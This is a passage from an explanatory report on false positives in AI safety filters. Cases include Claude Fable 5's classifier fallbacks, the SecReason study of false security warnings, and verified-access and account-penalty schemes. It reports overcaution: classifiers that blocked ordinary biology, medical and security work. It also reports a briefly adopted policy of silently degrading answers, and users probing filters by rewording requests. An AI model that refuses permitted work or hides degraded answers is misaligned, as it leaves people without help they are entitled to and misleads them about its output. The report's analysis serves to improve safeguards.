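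Referral also requires someone to take the referred cases. When the researchers scored the original text instead of replacing it with a referral message, Qwen's violation rate with structured recovery rose from 2.5% to 49.5%, while Sonnet's rose only from zero to 0.5%.

### What the physician's review measured

An emergency physician also reviewed 50 outputs from a larger test with Llama 3.1 70B, 30 that the filter had delivered and 20 that it had intercepted. The physician rated five of the 30 delivered outputs as potentially harmful (16.7%, 95% interval 7.3% to 33.6%), and two of those as potentially catastrophic. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result, that the rules weren't designed to catch.

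For each of the 20 intercepted outputs, the physician saw only the message that replaced the answer, which told the patient to consult a healthcare provider. The physician rated none of these messages as potentially harmful, but those ratings don't show whether the original answers were safe, so the study can't provide a false-positive rate.

In the larger test, the filter with repair withheld about 2% of 2,935 answers, or roughly 59, so false flags kept at most that many acceptable answers from patients. Blocking alone would have withheld 8.7%, or about 255.

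The physician also found that all 20 replacement messages lacked critical information, so when the filter blocks an acceptable answer, the patient gets a message without that information.

### When a repair damages a correct output

Repair can turn a correct output into a wrong one, even though it seems gentler than blocking. Suppose the hospital's filter prompts the drafting model to cut the cancer patient's 200 mg of morphine to below the 100 mg limit. The model changes it to 90 mg, and the filter passes the new draft. The patient could then suffer severe pain and withdrawal symptoms, and the false flag that caused them would no longer appear anywhere as an error.

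*SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) measured this kind of damage in code. The study took 15 programming tasks that two models had always completed securely, then weakened the security rules so that they would flag harmless code. Some rules flagged code that any correct solution needs, such as a call to a hashing library in a hashing task. Others flagged code the model could replace with an equivalent.

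Han and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the false warnings. One gave the warning after the program was complete and asked the model to regenerate it. The other, their system SecReason, inserted the warning while the model was still drafting the code in its reasoning. The table shows the share of 75 runs that produced code that didn't work.

| Model and method | No false warnings | Replaceable part flagged | Essential part flagged |
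|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, warning after completion | 5.3% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.6, warning during drafting | 2.7% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 4, warning after completion | 0.0% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 4, warning during drafting | 1.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

False warnings after completion also increased median token use to between 2.8 and 4.4 times the usual amount, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 times for warnings during drafting. The exact failure rates are uncertain because the 75 runs repeated only 15 tasks.

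Han and colleagues found that when a false warning came after completion, the models accepted it in 75% of the rounds they examined and tried to remove harmless code. During drafting, the models explicitly rejected the false warning in 45% of runs and checked the suggested fix against their plan in another 38%.

A model that can reject a false warning might also reject a correct one. This rarely seemed to happen in the main experiment, which used tasks where the models often wrote vulnerable code. At most 3.1% of runs ended with working but insecure code when warnings came during drafting, compared with up to 4.6% when they came after completion. However, the researchers had tuned the warning rules to those tasks, and these rules were 98.2% precise. Standard public rules were 59.8% precise on the same models' code.

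An operator who uses repair should therefore keep the original output and test the new version against both the original task and the safety rule. For code, that means rerunning the functional tests, and for the hospital, comparing the new dose with the patient's current orders. The repair instruction should also let the model dispute the flag. An objection shouldn't clear the flag, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the operator can send the case to a reviewer instead of forcing the model to make a harmful change.

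### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

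Sending flagged requests to a less capable model makes sense when the danger depends on the model's ability. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, whereas Opus 4.8 was less capable but still useful. A user whose harmless question was flagged would at least get an answer from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of acceptable requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The rate for specialists could also be much higher than the average. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If 3% of all sessions were about those subjects, all of them could have triggered the fallback without bringing the average above 5%.

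Users soon reported false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, but no longer did when the article was published. According to IlSoftware.it, immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

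These examples show that the rule itself was too broad, but not how common false flags were. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology at launch and expected many false positives. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic considered the inconvenience of false positives acceptable because misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

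A fallback can also make a model hard to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic suspended access to the model for a time. After access returned, according to rentierdigital, nine of the 12 debugging tasks in one small coding benchmark went to Opus 4.8. All nine were scored as zero, so the result measured how often the fallback occurred more than how well Fable 5 could debug.

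### Hidden degradation

Anthropic initially treated requests for help developing advanced language models differently. According to the system card (a document about a model's capabilities and risks), quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at these tasks by changing the prompt or altering the model's behavior internally. The company would not notify the user or switch to another model.

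Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). It said the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to build competing models.

Even a very rare false positive does more damage when it is hidden. mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can work around a visible refusal but can't detect a silent reduction in quality. An engineer building a small model for an ordinary product might spend days on a bad suggestion without suspecting the filter. A researcher might publish a comparison that understates what the model can do. Neither would report the error, so Anthropic would lose one of the main ways to find it.

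One argument for hiding safeguards from users is that visible ones may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve (WinBuzzer, 2026). Someone who sees a notice after each flag can keep rewording a forbidden request until no notice appears. The developer may then have to widen the rule to catch the reworded versions, and the wider rule also catches more harmless requests.

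Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that software developers would receive a reason for any refusal. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff," but it kept the restriction, citing its terms of service and national security.

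An operator can reduce probing of the filter without hiding the action taken on a flag. The notice can name the general rule but leave out the exact words or score that triggered the flag, and the operator can limit repeated attempts at the same request.

### Changes after the launch

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, and retrained it. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now trigger the classifier much less often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

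The 85% applies to all biology fallbacks, so it isn't the reduction in the false-positive rate. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (research that could help or harm people), but the announcement doesn't give a miss rate. It also says the classifier has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests close to the boundary even though they are very likely harmless.

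Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% may be the same reduction Anthropic announced in August, so multiplying the two would be a mistake.

Complaints continued in November, when techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Code had found a security problem in the developer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. Anthropic says any user can look for vulnerabilities in their own code and patch known issues. If the developer's account is accurate, the flag was false under the company's own policy. He fixed the problem with GLM 5.3, an openly available model hosted in Europe.

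### Verified access

Anthropic mainly deals with false flags on professionals' work by relaxing some safeguards for people and organizations it has vetted. Its Cyber Verification Program covers work such as malware analysis, which the filters may otherwise interrupt. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed an expansion of the program to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos models are closely related to Fable but have fewer restrictions, and only vetted organizations can use them.

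Checking a user's identity gives the filter information that isn't in the conversation. This is useful because the text of a request often can't show its purpose. A vaccine developer may need to grow the same pathogen as someone making a weapon, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise their work as ordinary research.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people asking detailed virology questions intends harm, and that verification accepts 90% of legitimate applicants but only 5% of malicious ones. About one in 18,000 of the people accepted would then intend harm, so an operator could set a much higher threshold for flagging this group. But the 10% of legitimate applicants who are rejected would still face the old false-positive rate, as would everyone who never applied.

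Anthropic's program exempts verified users from only some rules. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) limits the approval to one organization and the uses described in its application. Anthropic continues to monitor the work and can withdraw approval. Some activities, including large-scale data theft, remain blocked for everyone in the program.

There are three main objections to this approach:

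- **Delay.** One version of Anthropic's help page aims for a decision within two business days, and another within seven. Either can be too long for someone whose system is under attack.
- **Identity checks and privacy.** The developer who complained in November objected to providing a passport or other identification and to losing his exemption from data retention. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the identity documents and that Anthropic doesn't copy them, though it can view them when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can detect misuse, but some organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it.
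- **Unequal access.** Large organizations can apply more easily than independent researchers. Access also depends on the platform, with extra conditions for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Biologists have had fewer options. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only in September. Anthropic says it is developing access for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled its first participants, but Fable models still block professional biology and drug development work.

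Another objection in the November complaint is that criminals will use models without safeguards. This objection is stronger when an unrestricted model can do the same task, as GLM 5.3 apparently could in this case, than when only the restricted model has the dangerous ability. An operator should therefore check whether openly available models can do the blocked tasks, and relax the rule where blocking no longer prevents much harm.

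### Notices and appeals

A notice lets users tell a filter's mistake from a poor answer. It should state that the filter acted, which general rule it applied, whether another model answered and how to report a mistake.

According to Anthropic's statement in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, users can report a false flag on Fable 5 by sending feedback in Claude Code, clicking a thumbs-down button in the chat application or filing an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic says these reports help it tune the classifiers. It also keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

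Reports of false flags help operators find new kinds of error, but they are a poor way to estimate how common errors are. Suppose 1,000 chemists and 1,000 students each receive one false flag, and 20% of the chemists but only 1% of the students report it. The operator would receive 200 reports from chemists and 10 from students, and might conclude that students rarely receive false flags. A random sample of flags would show that both groups were equally affected.

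The decision on an appeal can also come too late to help the person who appealed, as happened with the breast cancer post on Instagram. The operator should set the deadline for a decision based on how soon the user needs the output. If no reviewer can meet that deadline, the operator should respond to the flag in another way, such as by using a weaker model or giving a more limited answer.

### Penalties on accounts

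Repeated flags can lead to penalties that last much longer than a single blocked answer. OpenAI describes a series of responses for developers who build on its models. When a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI may first delay the answer while it runs more checks. If the answer passes, the false flag has caused only a short wait.

An organization that repeatedly reaches a high risk level receives errors and a warning email from OpenAI. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the organization's access to the model. Developers can attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI reserves these individual blocks for violations it considers highly certain, but it says it currently can't unblock an identifier.

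This arrangement protects other customers from one person's misuse. But permanently blocking someone because of an automated flag is risky, since even a highly confident classifier can be wrong.

Counting flags also penalizes people who work on sensitive subjects. Suppose an operator suspends any account that gets five flags in a month. A toxicologist sends 2,000 harmless requests, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, and so can expect ten false flags. If the errors are independent, the toxicologist has about a 97% chance of being suspended. Someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests about cooking, each with a 0.01% chance of a false flag, has about a one in 440,000 chance.

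An operator should base lasting penalties on violations that a person has confirmed, and make every penalty reversible. While a person reviews the flags, the operator can limit restrictions to the kind of request that raised them. A toxicologist whose requests were flagged, for example, could then still use the model to write a grant application or check a spreadsheet.
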